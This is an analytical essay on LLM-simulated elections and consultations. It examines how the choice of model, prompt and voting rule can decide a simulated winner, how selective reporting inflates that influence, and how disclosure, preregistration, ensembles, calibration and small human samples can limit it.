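A voting rule protects best against a model's errors when several options can win, the margins are wide and the errors are independent. It gives little protection against errors that shift votes in the same direction when the race is close and for a single office, and none when there are only two candidates.

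The voting rule is also part of the configuration. With the true preferences in the three-candidate example, Calder wins under plurality with 40% of first choices, while Lund wins under Borda and beats both rivals head to head. A researcher could defend any of these rules in advance, and resistance to random errors would be a legitimate reason to choose one.

In a public election, the law sets the voting rule before anyone votes. Aarau also promoted the method of equal shares while residents were still proposing projects. But someone simulating a consultation can count the same ballots under every rule in seconds and then choose which result to report.

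## Does whoever configures the simulation choose the winner?

If different settings can produce different winners, the person who picks the settings seems to pick the winner too. The argument has four premises:

1. Several configurations are defensible.
2. They give different winners.
3. Nothing available before the vote shows which of them is right.
4. One person or organisation selects the configuration.

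It follows that this selection settles who wins, even if nobody means to favour a candidate.

Whoever configures the simulation can settle who wins without choosing the winner, just as someone who cuts a shuffled deck settles which card comes up without choosing it. The argument shows only that another defensible configuration would have produced another winner. How much control the person has over the result depends on what they know when they select the configuration.

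Whoever configures the simulation cannot always choose the winner. In Kang's simulations of South Korea's 2017 election, the Democrat won with every model, prompt and scenario. Cummins warns that researchers using silicon samples in general could arrive at "essentially any result" if they have no good basis for their choices, but that is too strong for elections.

### Defensible settings that disagree

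Cummins considers most, if not all, of the choices in both of his studies defensible in principle. But a good reason for a choice often supports several options. Zhou and colleagues said they used a Chinese model to avoid American models' possible biases, which applies equally to the April and September 2024 versions of Qwen-Max. Both versions existed before the election, but with the same neutral context they produced different winners in Georgia, with results 26 points apart.

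Once researchers know how much results vary between configurations, arguably no single configuration is defensible. That is a good reason not to announce a winner from one run. But if a newspaper or council acts on one run anyway, whoever chose its configuration has no less influence.

Whether defensible configurations give different winners depends on the election. In Makerfield, changing only the model changed the winner. The share of configurations each candidate wins also matters. If Calder wins in 95 of 100 defensible configurations, someone could still publish one of the other five, but anyone who reran the simulation with a few other settings would probably find that Calder usually wins. If the configurations were evenly split, reruns would not show that the published result was unusual.

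Whoever configures the simulation only partly chooses the winner, because they also rely on other people's decisions. Gallup Korea's figures gave Kang's electorate its large group of moderates, and OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" to a newer model during the 2024 US campaign. Accepting such defaults is still a choice. Similarly, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) argues in *Trump +1 in Florida* that opinion polls usually have no reasonable unadjusted number, so some adjustment is needed.

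### How far past elections narrow the choice

The obvious way to find the right configuration is to try the candidates on past elections. Kang's results allow a test of this. Suppose that before the 2025 presidential election, someone had known how the four models did in the four main elections from 2017 to 2024:

| Model | Right winners, 2017–2024 | Average error, 2017–2024 | Winner in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
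| EXAONE | 4 of 4 | 6.6 points | Wrong |
| DeepSeek | 3 of 4 | 8.9 points | Right |
| Qwen3 | 2 of 4 | 6.3 points | Right |
| Llama | 2 of 4 | 10.8 points | Right |

EXAONE was clearly the best model at predicting past winners, with a perfect record, but it was the only one that got the 2025 winner wrong. Qwen3 was slightly better at predicting past vote shares, and it got the 2025 winner right. Both measures are reasonable grounds for choosing a model, so the choice of measure would have determined the predicted winner. One election can't show that past records are generally misleading.

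Past elections are much more useful for exposing bad configurations. Kang's plain prompt missed the real vote shares by far more than the full prompt, so nobody who had seen its errors could defend using it. Zhou and colleagues' runs with Llama 3.1 gave Trump more than 70% in every swing state, so a comparison with the real results would rule them out too.

The remaining configurations can still give different results. In a two-candidate race, underestimating the leader's share by 6.5 points reverses any lead below 13 points. Five of Kang's six elections were closer than that, as were all seven American swing states in 2024. Two models with equally good records could therefore predict different winners in any of them.

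A good record may also come partly from the model remembering the results. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that removing names and dates from the prompt does not fully solve this, because the model can often infer which event it is. They conclude that many claims about prediction in this field go beyond what the models can do.

### Blind choices and plausible results

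A researcher who fixes every setting before seeing any result has no control over the winner. If half of the defensible configurations favour Calder, Calder has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the researcher wants. Zhou and colleagues' choice of model, which they call "fortuitous", may have been close to this case. The result is still arbitrary, and blind choices do not always balance out over many elections. If most researchers pick the same popular model for the same good reasons, their errors will tend to favour the same side.

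Whoever configures the simulation can also influence the winner without noticing, by preferring settings that give plausible results. Kang had a good reason to change the early prompt under which nearly all moderates voted for progressive candidates. But Kang then aimed for moderates to split about evenly, describing this as the expected behaviour of genuine swing voters.

A seemingly neutral even split between progressives and conservatives comes close to fixing the result. Kang's electorate was divided this way, so a prompt that matched the split exactly would have predicted a tie in every two-party race, including the 2022 local elections, which the conservatives won by 10 points. The prompt often missed the split, and the winner depended largely on those misses.

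Uneven checking has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher expects Calder to win. If she does, the researcher publishes the result. If Novak wins, the researcher looks for a mistake, finds a questionable setting, changes it and accepts the next result. With half of all configurations on each side and independent results, Calder's chance is

50% + 50% × 50% = 75%

The researcher may have had a sound reason for the change, but looking for problems only after one of the two outcomes introduces bias.

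### Selection after seeing the results

Someone who wants a particular winner and sees the results before deciding which one to publish has better odds still. If the wanted candidate wins in a proportion q of defensible configurations, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries gives the wanted result is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If half of all configurations favour each side, three tries are enough 87.5% of the time, since 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The table adds less favourable cases and the cost at Kang's price of about 25 cents per election:

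| Configurations in which the wanted candidate wins | 1 try ($0.25) | 3 tries ($0.75) | 10 tries ($2.50) | 50 tries ($12.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | practically 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |

Kang estimates that one professional, nationally representative telephone poll costs about $50,000, which would pay for 200,000 simulated elections. A client who dislikes a poll's result will rarely pay for another poll, but cost does not discourage anyone from running another simulation. Readers cannot tell from a published result how many others its author discarded.

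Real tries are not independent, however. Rerunning a configuration with newly drawn voters hardly counts as a new try. With EXAONE, the conservative led by 16.8 points in 2025, and a new draw of 5,000 voters would typically move that lead by only about 1.4 points, so fifty new draws would almost certainly all give the same winner.

Tries that differ in one setting still share all the others. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that with probability r the shared settings decide the winner in all three tries, and that otherwise the tries are independent. With an even split between the candidates, the chance of getting the wanted winner at least once is

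r × 50% + (1 − r) × 87.5%

If r is one half, this is about 69%. If r is 1, three tries are no better than one.

Nobody has measured r for simulated elections. In Zhou and colleagues' Georgia test, four of the six models kept the same leader when given the neutral context instead of none. About three would be expected to do so by chance, so six models are too few to tell how strong the dependence is.

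Dependence can also help the selector, who can learn something from each result about how the settings affect the total and use it to choose the next try. The chance of finding the wanted winner can then be higher than the formula suggests.

The even split is also an assumption. Of the twelve Georgia results without slanted context, Trump led in four and Harris in eight. At those rates, three independent tries would include at least one Trump lead 70% of the time and at least one Harris lead 96% of the time.

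### When the margin is wide

If every defensible configuration gives the same winner, whoever chooses among them has no influence over who wins. Kang suggests that a cheap simulation could identify races close enough to justify an expensive poll, and argues that it does not need to be accurate to within 2 points to detect a 15-point lead.

Kang's own results show that a single simulation is not enough for this. For the 2025 election, EXAONE put the losing candidate ahead by 16.8 points. For 2020, Qwen3 put the conservatives ahead by 0.9 points, suggesting a very close race, but the Democrats won by 8.3 points.

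Every configuration will produce the same winner only if the lead is wide compared with the spread between configurations. In Georgia, the twelve leads spanned 26 points. In another race with the same spread, the midpoint of the leads would have to be more than 13 points from zero for every configuration to produce the same winner. In South Korea in 2025, the four models' leads spanned 62.6 points, so the midpoint would have to be more than 31 points from zero. Few contested elections have margins that wide, and when they do, people usually know who will win without a simulation.

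Whoever configures a simulation to replace a real vote faces a further difficulty, because nobody knows the real margin. The only evidence of whether it is wide comes from the simulations themselves.

### Pollsters have discretion too

Human polls also depend on their makers' choices. The New York Times' *How four pollsters, and The Upshot, interpreted 867 poll responses* (2016) describes an experiment with a poll of likely voters in Florida. The newspaper gave its raw data to four teams and asked each to estimate Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump. The table includes the newspaper's own estimate, made with Siena College:

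| Team | Estimate | How the team identified likely voters |
|---|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton by 4 | Excluded the 7% who said they were unlikely to vote |
| Franklin | Clinton by 3 | Kept people who said they were "almost certain" to vote |
| Ruffini | Clinton by 1 | Used records of past voting |
| The New York Times and Siena College | Clinton by 1 | Took an approach similar to Ruffini's |
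| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump by 1 | Used records of past voting |

The teams all used the same interviews, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. The newspaper called all the teams' decisions sensible and defensible. Gelman's team differed from the others mainly because it adjusted for party registration, after finding more registered Democrats in the sample than it expected among Florida's voters.

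Trump won the state by 1.19 points (*Accuracy of 2016 Polls*, 2016), so the estimate that disagreed with all the others came closest. This is weak evidence that Gelman's team had the best method, because opinion may have shifted between September and November. Gelman (2016) wrote after the election that he had not taken the result too seriously because it came from just one poll, "but maybe I should've".

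Pollsters' choices can change the size of a lead without changing who leads. In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*, the political scientist Josh Clinton (2024) weighted one national survey of 1,718 people in several defensible ways. Harris led by 9.0 points when he matched the sample to the 2020 electorate's demographics, but by 0.9 when he also matched it to Gallup's figures for party identification. She led under every weighting, although Trump went on to win the popular vote.

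The leads in simulated elections are spread much more widely:

| Exercise | What varied | Range of leads | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida poll, 2016 | Five teams' adjustments | Clinton by 4 to Trump by 1 | 5 points |
| National poll, 2024 | Weighting | Harris by 9.0 to Harris by 0.9 | 8.1 points |
| Simulated Georgia, 2024 | Six models, with no context or a neutral one | Harris by 16.1 to Trump by 10.0 | 26.1 points |
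| Simulated South Korea, 2025 | Four models | Lee by 45.8 to Kim by 16.8 | 62.6 points |

Ranges tend to grow with the number of results, so standard deviations make a fairer comparison. Gelman calculates that the Florida leads had a standard deviation of about 2 points, or 1 point for each candidate's share, and considers that fairly small. The same calculation for the twelve Georgia leads gives about 8.7 points.

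The comparison is still somewhat unfair to simulations, because the pollsters all worked from the same answers. They could weight respondents differently but could not change anyone's answer. Changing the model in a simulated election replaces every answer. When Kang kept the simulated answers and only reweighted them by turnout, the average error barely changed. Most of the extra freedom that people running simulations have therefore seems to come from generating the answers, which pollsters have to collect from respondents.

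Polls can still be wrong about the winner. In 2016, polling averages had Hillary Clinton ahead by 0.6 points in Florida, 4.0 in Michigan and 3.7 in Pennsylvania, but Trump won all three.

Pollsters are also drawn to plausible results. According to the New York Times article, its author would have dreaded publishing a 10-point lead for Clinton. Pollsters call it herding when they make choices that bring their results closer to expectations. Silver, in *There’s more herding in swing state polls than at a sheep farm*, argues that herding may make individual polls more accurate but makes polling averages less accurate, because an average works best with independent estimates. Josh Clinton asks whether the 2024 polls were nearly tied because voters were, because pollsters thought the race was, or both. If a researcher adjusts a simulation until it resembles the polls, the result likewise adds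 little to what the polls already showed.

The Florida experiment also differed from most simulated elections in that five teams worked separately and published all five answers, so no single team settled the result. A commenter on Gelman's post raised the case of a lone researcher who runs all the models while looking for a particular effect. Someone who configures a simulation alone is much closer to that researcher's position.

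### Forecasts and substitute votes

A wrong forecast can mislead donors or discourage voters, but the votes still decide who takes office. When a simulation replaces the vote, the simulated total is the decision, or at least the evidence for it, so an arbitrary choice of model could determine whether a town gets a new bus lane.

Forecasters also find out when they were wrong. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024) notes that nobody could know whether that year's changes in weighting had made polls more accurate until officials counted the votes. A simulation that replaces an election can't be checked this way. If Kang's first simulation of 2017 had been used in place of the vote, the result would have shown almost no support for Ahn Cheol-soo, and no official count would have revealed that a fifth of the electorate favored him.

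People who answer a poll speak for themselves, and everyone else can still vote. Residents in a simulated consultation may never learn what answers the model gave for people like them. Even if a resident objects, one person's opinion does not show that the total was wrong. Proving that would take a survey or a vote, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

A simulated consultation gives no new legal power to a council that would otherwise have decided without asking anyone. But residents know whom to hold responsible when councillors decide openly, and the simulation obscures this by presenting the decision as the residents' own preference, even if another defensible model would have produced the opposite result.

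Cummins also worries about using silicon samples for vulnerable or hard-to-reach groups. Researchers have not found a reliable configuration even for typical survey respondents, who are probably well represented in the training data. Simulating people who are poorly represented there could create an "illusion of representation" while their own views go unheard. A council is also least likely to have real answers from these groups to compare with the simulated ones.

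Some researchers who build or review simulations recommend narrower uses for them. Kang presents the Korean work as a way to diagnose models, not as a replacement for polling. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked whether simulated people varied as much as real ones. Most of those that checked found too little variation. When variation is too low, Wu and colleagues argue, researchers should claim only broad qualitative patterns in group behaviour. By that standard, a simulation might support the claim that older residents are more sceptical of a bus lane, but not the claim that 51% of the town opposes it.

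## Reporting rules, ensembles and calibration

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit how much the person configuring a simulation can influence its result. Some restrict what that person may choose or leave unpublished, and others try to correct the simulated vote total.

### What to disclose

Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard, because studies leave undisclosed the same six choices that they varied in their own grid. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* offers a more detailed template. Combining the two and adding the choices specific to elections gives this list:

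- the survey or census behind the electorate, and any reweighting
- the exact text of every prompt, including the context, and the order of the candidates
- the exact model version and the date of use or, for a downloaded model, the exact file
- the temperature or reasoning effort, other sampling settings, and limits on length and retries
- the rule for reading answers, and what happened to refusals and unreadable replies
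- the number of voters and runs, and the counting rule
- every prompt and model that the researcher tried and dropped

Refusals can change the winner of a simulated election. Suppose 48% of simulated voters would choose Calder and 52% Novak, but the model refuses to answer for one Novak voter in ten. If the researcher drops the refusals, Calder wins with 50.6%. Losses can be much larger than this. In Cummins's second study, every configuration started with 500 respondents, but one that still produced a result had complete answers for only six. *Validating LLMs in social science* found that researchers often overlook how they extract answers or treat it as a technicality.

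Disclosing a simulation's settings lets other people rerun it with different ones, provided that the model still exists, but doesn't restrict which settings researchers choose. Publishing the code is not enough, because it reproduces the final configuration without revealing the abandoned ones. Ye and colleagues therefore propose an audit card where researchers state which choices they varied, which results held, which changed and what they left untested.

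### Fixing the configuration in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to a method before collecting data. It prevents researchers from choosing a configuration because they like its result. Cummins recommends fixing the purpose of the sample, the human data to compare against and the measure of success before generating any answers. The measure matters because, in Kang's backtests, ranking the models by their accuracy on past winners would have led to different predictions for 2025 than ranking them by their accuracy on past vote shares.

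The commitment has to cover robustness checks too. Suppose each of six models is equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others. If three models are named in advance, there is a 12.5% chance that all three favour Calder. But a researcher who runs all six and reports only three has a 66% chance of finding three that favour her, and can then truthfully write that three different models agree.

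John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it removes the main obstacle to trying many settings. Enforcement is the harder problem, since a researcher could run hundreds of simulations in private and then register the one that worked. The template has researchers report their pilot tests and state that data collection has not begun, but both depend on their honesty.

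*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter commitment, where researchers register the analysis now and run it on the next model to be released. Because that model doesn't exist yet, they can't tune the prompt to it. Researchers should also have to name the company in advance, since otherwise they will soon have several "next" models to choose from.

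Preregistration makes a forecast honest but no more accurate, because researchers can commit in good faith to a bad configuration. If Zhou and colleagues had tuned their swing-state simulation on the April 2024 version of Qwen-Max and committed to the September version, their published forecast would have been right in only two of seven states.

Researchers can instead preregister a set of configurations and a rule for combining their results. One strict rule would be to name a winner only if the same candidate comes first in every configuration.

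### Publishing all the results

Suppose a researcher has ten defensible configurations of the race between Calder and Novak, using three models with different numbers of wordings:

| Model | Calder's share with each wording | Configurations Calder wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54%, 53%, 52%, 52%, 51% | 5 of 5 |
| B | 51%, 48%, 47% | 1 of 3 |
| C | 49%, 46% | 0 of 2 |

Someone who published a single result could report anything from an 8-point win for Calder to an 8-point win for Novak. An honest summary would be that Calder comes first in six of the ten configurations, and that Calder's vote share ranges from 46% to 54% across all ten.

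But Calder's six wins in ten depend on how many wordings the researcher tried with each model. If each model counts equally, she wins (100% + 33% + 0%) / 3 = 44% of the time. Her average share falls from 50.3% to 49.5%, so she no longer wins on average either. Dropping Model C as outdated would give her six wins in eight.

A researcher summarizing the results could defensibly weight configurations equally, weight models equally or leave out old models. The researcher still has to choose, but publishing every result lets readers see how much the summary depends on that choice and apply their own weights.

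### Which errors cancel in an average

Randomising the order of the candidates is the easiest of these checks to justify, because a voter's choice in the simulation shouldn't depend on the order. If Calder gets a share a when every prompt lists her first and b when every prompt lists her second, a random order gives about

(a + b) / 2

If a candidate gets 54% when the candidates are listed in one order and 50% when the order is reversed, her average is 52%. One of the Pennsylvania voters whose answers Zhou and colleagues published gave a 20-point lead to whichever candidate was listed second. Averaging the two orders turns that voter's answer into a tie.

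Averaging over wordings works the same way. Each wording has an error it shares with the others and an error of its own. If the individual errors are independent and typically 4 points, they add only 1 point of error to the average of 16 wordings, because their contribution shrinks with the square root of the number of wordings. The shared error is a common shift, which neither kind of averaging removes.

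Averaging across prompt versions can still give the wrong winner. Across Zhou and colleagues' eight versions of the Pennsylvania context, Harris averages 46.5% and Trump 41.9%, although Trump won the state. Leaving out the two versions that omit Harris's position on abortion widens her lead from 4.6 to 8.8 points. The eight versions give the simulated voters different information, so there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

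Researchers who average over models also have to choose a context. Zhou and colleagues report two sets of Georgia results with a neutral context. Averaged over the six models, Harris leads by 3.1 points in one set and Trump leads by 6.9 points in the other.

Averaging models works best when they err in opposite directions. For South Korea's 2025 election, Kang averaged Qwen3, which had Lee far ahead, with EXAONE, which had Kim far ahead. The average gave Lee 51.5%, 3 points below his real share of the votes for the two main candidates. But Kang chose this pair after seeing that their errors were opposite, and nobody would know which models to pair in a new election.

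### Instructions to be fair, and steering inside the model

Qi and colleagues tested whether a model could correct its own errors about groups. With their two longer prompts, one with an added fairness instruction and one with separate blocks, they wanted to stop it from under-representing racial and ethnic communities. The table gives Claude's largest error for any racial group, in percentage points:

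| Election | Basic prompt | Fairness instruction | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| 2016 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| 2020 | 12.4 | 25.8 | 13.5 |

The fairness instruction more than doubled Claude's error in all three elections, although the 2016 increase could be due to chance. In 2012, for example, Claude's overestimate of the Democratic share among Asian and Pacific Islander voters grew from 4 to 14 points. The increases with separate blocks were smaller and not statistically significant. With Llama, the instruction lowered the largest racial error each time, but the decrease was never statistically significant.

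In 2020, the instruction widened the simulated differences between racial groups from 1.10 to 1.27 times their real size. Accuracy on individual votes did not reveal this error, since it rose slightly from 84.7% to 85.0%. The instruction also did not fix Claude's larger problem with gender, as the Democratic share among men remained 8 to 11 points too low in every election.

Qi and colleagues also tried to steer Llama by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They recorded the activations for 100 White voters and 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian voters, and found the main direction in which the second set differed from the first. They then shifted the activations for every voter slightly in that direction.

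Steering pushed the whole electorate towards the Democrats. In a trial with 200 voters, the Democratic share was 58% without steering, 65% at the lowest strength and 99% at four times that strength. Even in the full test, which used the lowest strength, the largest gender error rose from 5.2 to 10.1 points, and the largest racial error did not improve. Because every voter received the same push, the method could not correct groups whose errors ran in opposite directions. Steering each group separately might work better, but Qi and colleagues leave that to future work.

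### Kang's calibration adapter

Kang used certified election results to correct the simulated totals, by changing how much each simulated voter counts. The correction, which Kang calls an adapter, gives each voter the weight

w = exp(β(model, ideology) + β(ideology, province))

and then scales the weights so that they add up to the number of voters. Four models, three ideologies and 17 provinces make 4 × 3 + 3 × 17 = 63 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the weighted vote shares come close to the real results of past elections, with a penalty for large values. For a new election, Kang applies the learned weights to each model's simulated votes and averages the four models. The adapter never uses candidates' names.

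Take Qwen3's simulation of 2025, in which 74% of moderates voted for Lee. With all progressives behind him and no conservatives, he gets 61.5%. If the adapter counted each progressive as 0.8 of a voter and each conservative as 1.2, his share would be

0.8 × 26% + 48% × 0.74 = 56.3%

That is much closer to his real two-candidate share of 54.5%, but 74% of moderates still vote for him. The adapter offsets the model's error about moderates by reducing the number of progressives.

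To test the adapter, Kang trained it on four elections at a time and applied it to the fifth. The errors are in percentage points:

| Election left out | Error, simple average of four models | Error, adapter | Winner, simple average | Winner, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, president | 11.7 | 11.8 | Right | Right |
| 2020, parliament | 4.7 | 2.4 | Right | Right |
| 2022, president | 7.0 | 5.5 | Wrong | Wrong |
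| 2024, parliament | 1.3 | 4.8 | Right | Wrong |
| 2025, president | 5.8 | 4.7 | Right | Right |

The adapter reduced the average error only from 6.1 to 5.8 points, and it predicted one fewer winner correctly. Even this small gain may be overstated, because Kang chose the penalty strength based on its results in these same five elections. The simple average had a lower mean error than any single model, but it predicted a Democratic win every time, and the Democrats won four of the five elections.

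The 2022 local election was a stricter test because Kang had kept it out of the adapter's training. The adapter cut the average error in the parties' national vote shares from 2.29 to 1.57 points. But like the simple average, it got 12 of the 17 provinces right and predicted a Democratic win, although the conservatives won. EXAONE alone did better, with an error of 0.54 points and 15 correct provinces, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be the best model for that election.

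An error of 1.57 points seems too small to be consistent with a 10-point conservative win. Both figures can be correct if the winner is the party that won the most provinces, or if Kang averaged the error over many small parties. In either case, the simulation produced the wrong winner despite a low average error.

Kang also tested whether the adapter had learned anything specific from past elections. For the 2020 election, where it had helped most, Kang retrained it 100 times with the training results assigned to the wrong elections. These scrambled adapters had an average error of 2.80 points, and about half did at least as well as the real one, whose error was 2.36. Since the simple average was off by 4.7 points, most of the improvement apparently did not depend on matching simulations with the right results. The adapter may mainly have pulled the total towards a typical Korean election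 result.

*Matching-LLM* (2024) also used a past election, calibrating simulated votes for 6,571 ANES profiles to the 2020 US result and then applying the calibration to the contest between Trump and Harris. The researchers generated the simulated votes before the 2024 election, so the result could not have influenced the models, but they did not preregister the study. Such calibration works only if a model's error stays similar from one election to the next, and Qwen3's error changed direction between South Korean elections three months apart.

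### Correcting with a small human sample

Researchers can avoid that assumption by asking some real people about the current election. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examines simulations for which only a few human answers are available, and notes that models are not reliable survey respondents without further work. A standard correction from survey statistics shows what a small sample can contribute. The researcher simulates the whole electorate, including the people in the sample, and calculates

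corrected share = simulated share + average of (real vote − simulated vote) in the sample

with a vote for Calder counting as 1 and a vote for Novak as 0. If the simulation gives Calder 49%, but her real share in the sample is 3 points above the simulated share for the same people, the corrected figure is 52%. The common shift disappears, apart from sampling error, as long as the sample is representative and people answer truthfully.

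How precise the result is depends on how well the model predicts individual votes. The difference in the formula is 0 for every correct prediction and 1 or −1 for every wrong one, so with n people in the sample, the standard error is about

√((1 − accuracy) / n)

In an even race, this works out as follows for a sample of 1,000:

| Method | Standard error of Calder's share |
|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 1.6 points |
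| Corrected simulation, 85% accuracy | 1.2 points |
| Corrected simulation, 61% accuracy | 2.0 points |

Claude reached about 85% accuracy with the 2020 ANES respondents. At that accuracy, adding the simulation to a poll of 1,000 people makes it as precise as an ordinary poll of about 1,670. A simulation added at full weight improves a poll only if its accuracy is above 75%. GPT-4.1 reached 61% when it wasn't given voters' party or ideology, so adding its simulation at full weight would make the poll worse. Giving the simulation less weight avoids the loss, but at 61% accuracy the gain is very small.

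This correction greatly reduces the influence of whoever configures the simulation, because every configuration now produces an estimate of the same real share. Two configurations that disagree about one voter in five would typically give corrected shares only about 1.4 points apart. That could still change the winner of a close race, so the researcher should commit to a configuration in advance.

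Human data can also help researchers choose a configuration. Cummins recommends holding back part of the data to test the choice, though 85 people proved too few for this.

### When nobody has voted

A council simulating a vote on a bus lane has no past bus lane votes for training an adapter. It could use weights learned from general elections, but they would correct for party support, which may have little to do with support for the bus lane.

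In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that need little or no human data. They asked models to rate how harmful false or misleading claims could be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as people on average. If the men's average rating is 2 and the women's is 4, an overall average of 5 is impossible. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met the requirement that the overall rating fall between the other two for at least 80% of claims.

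The other check is whether groups differ where experts expect them to. Men and women should agree on trivial claims, such as that a circle is round, but not on claims about abortion. GPT-5-mini instead showed a small but significant gender difference on the trivial claims and none on abortion. None of the nine models passed both checks in full.

The council could run similar checks by comparing the simulated answers of younger residents, older residents and residents in general. Inconsistent answers would be a good reason to stop, but passing the checks would be little evidence of who should win, because a model that overstates support for the bus lane by 3 points in every group would still give consistent answers.

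Randomising the order of the options works just as well without human data. Preregistration still prevents the council from picking the result it wants, and disclosure lets opponents of the bus lane rerun the simulation with another model. Publishing all the results is probably the most useful of these checks, because it can show that an outcome is arbitrary even when nobody knows the right one. If half of the defensible configurations favour the bus lane, the simulation has not settled the question, and even if all of them do, they may share an error. Ye and colleagues would require the strongest robustness tests here, because the simulation is guiding policy.

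The council could also survey some residents and use their answers to correct the simulation. Cummins asks why researchers who need human data anyway would not just collect more of it. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would already give the council an estimate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If its predictions were given full weight, the simulation would improve on that estimate only if it correctly predicted more than about three quarters of those residents' answers.
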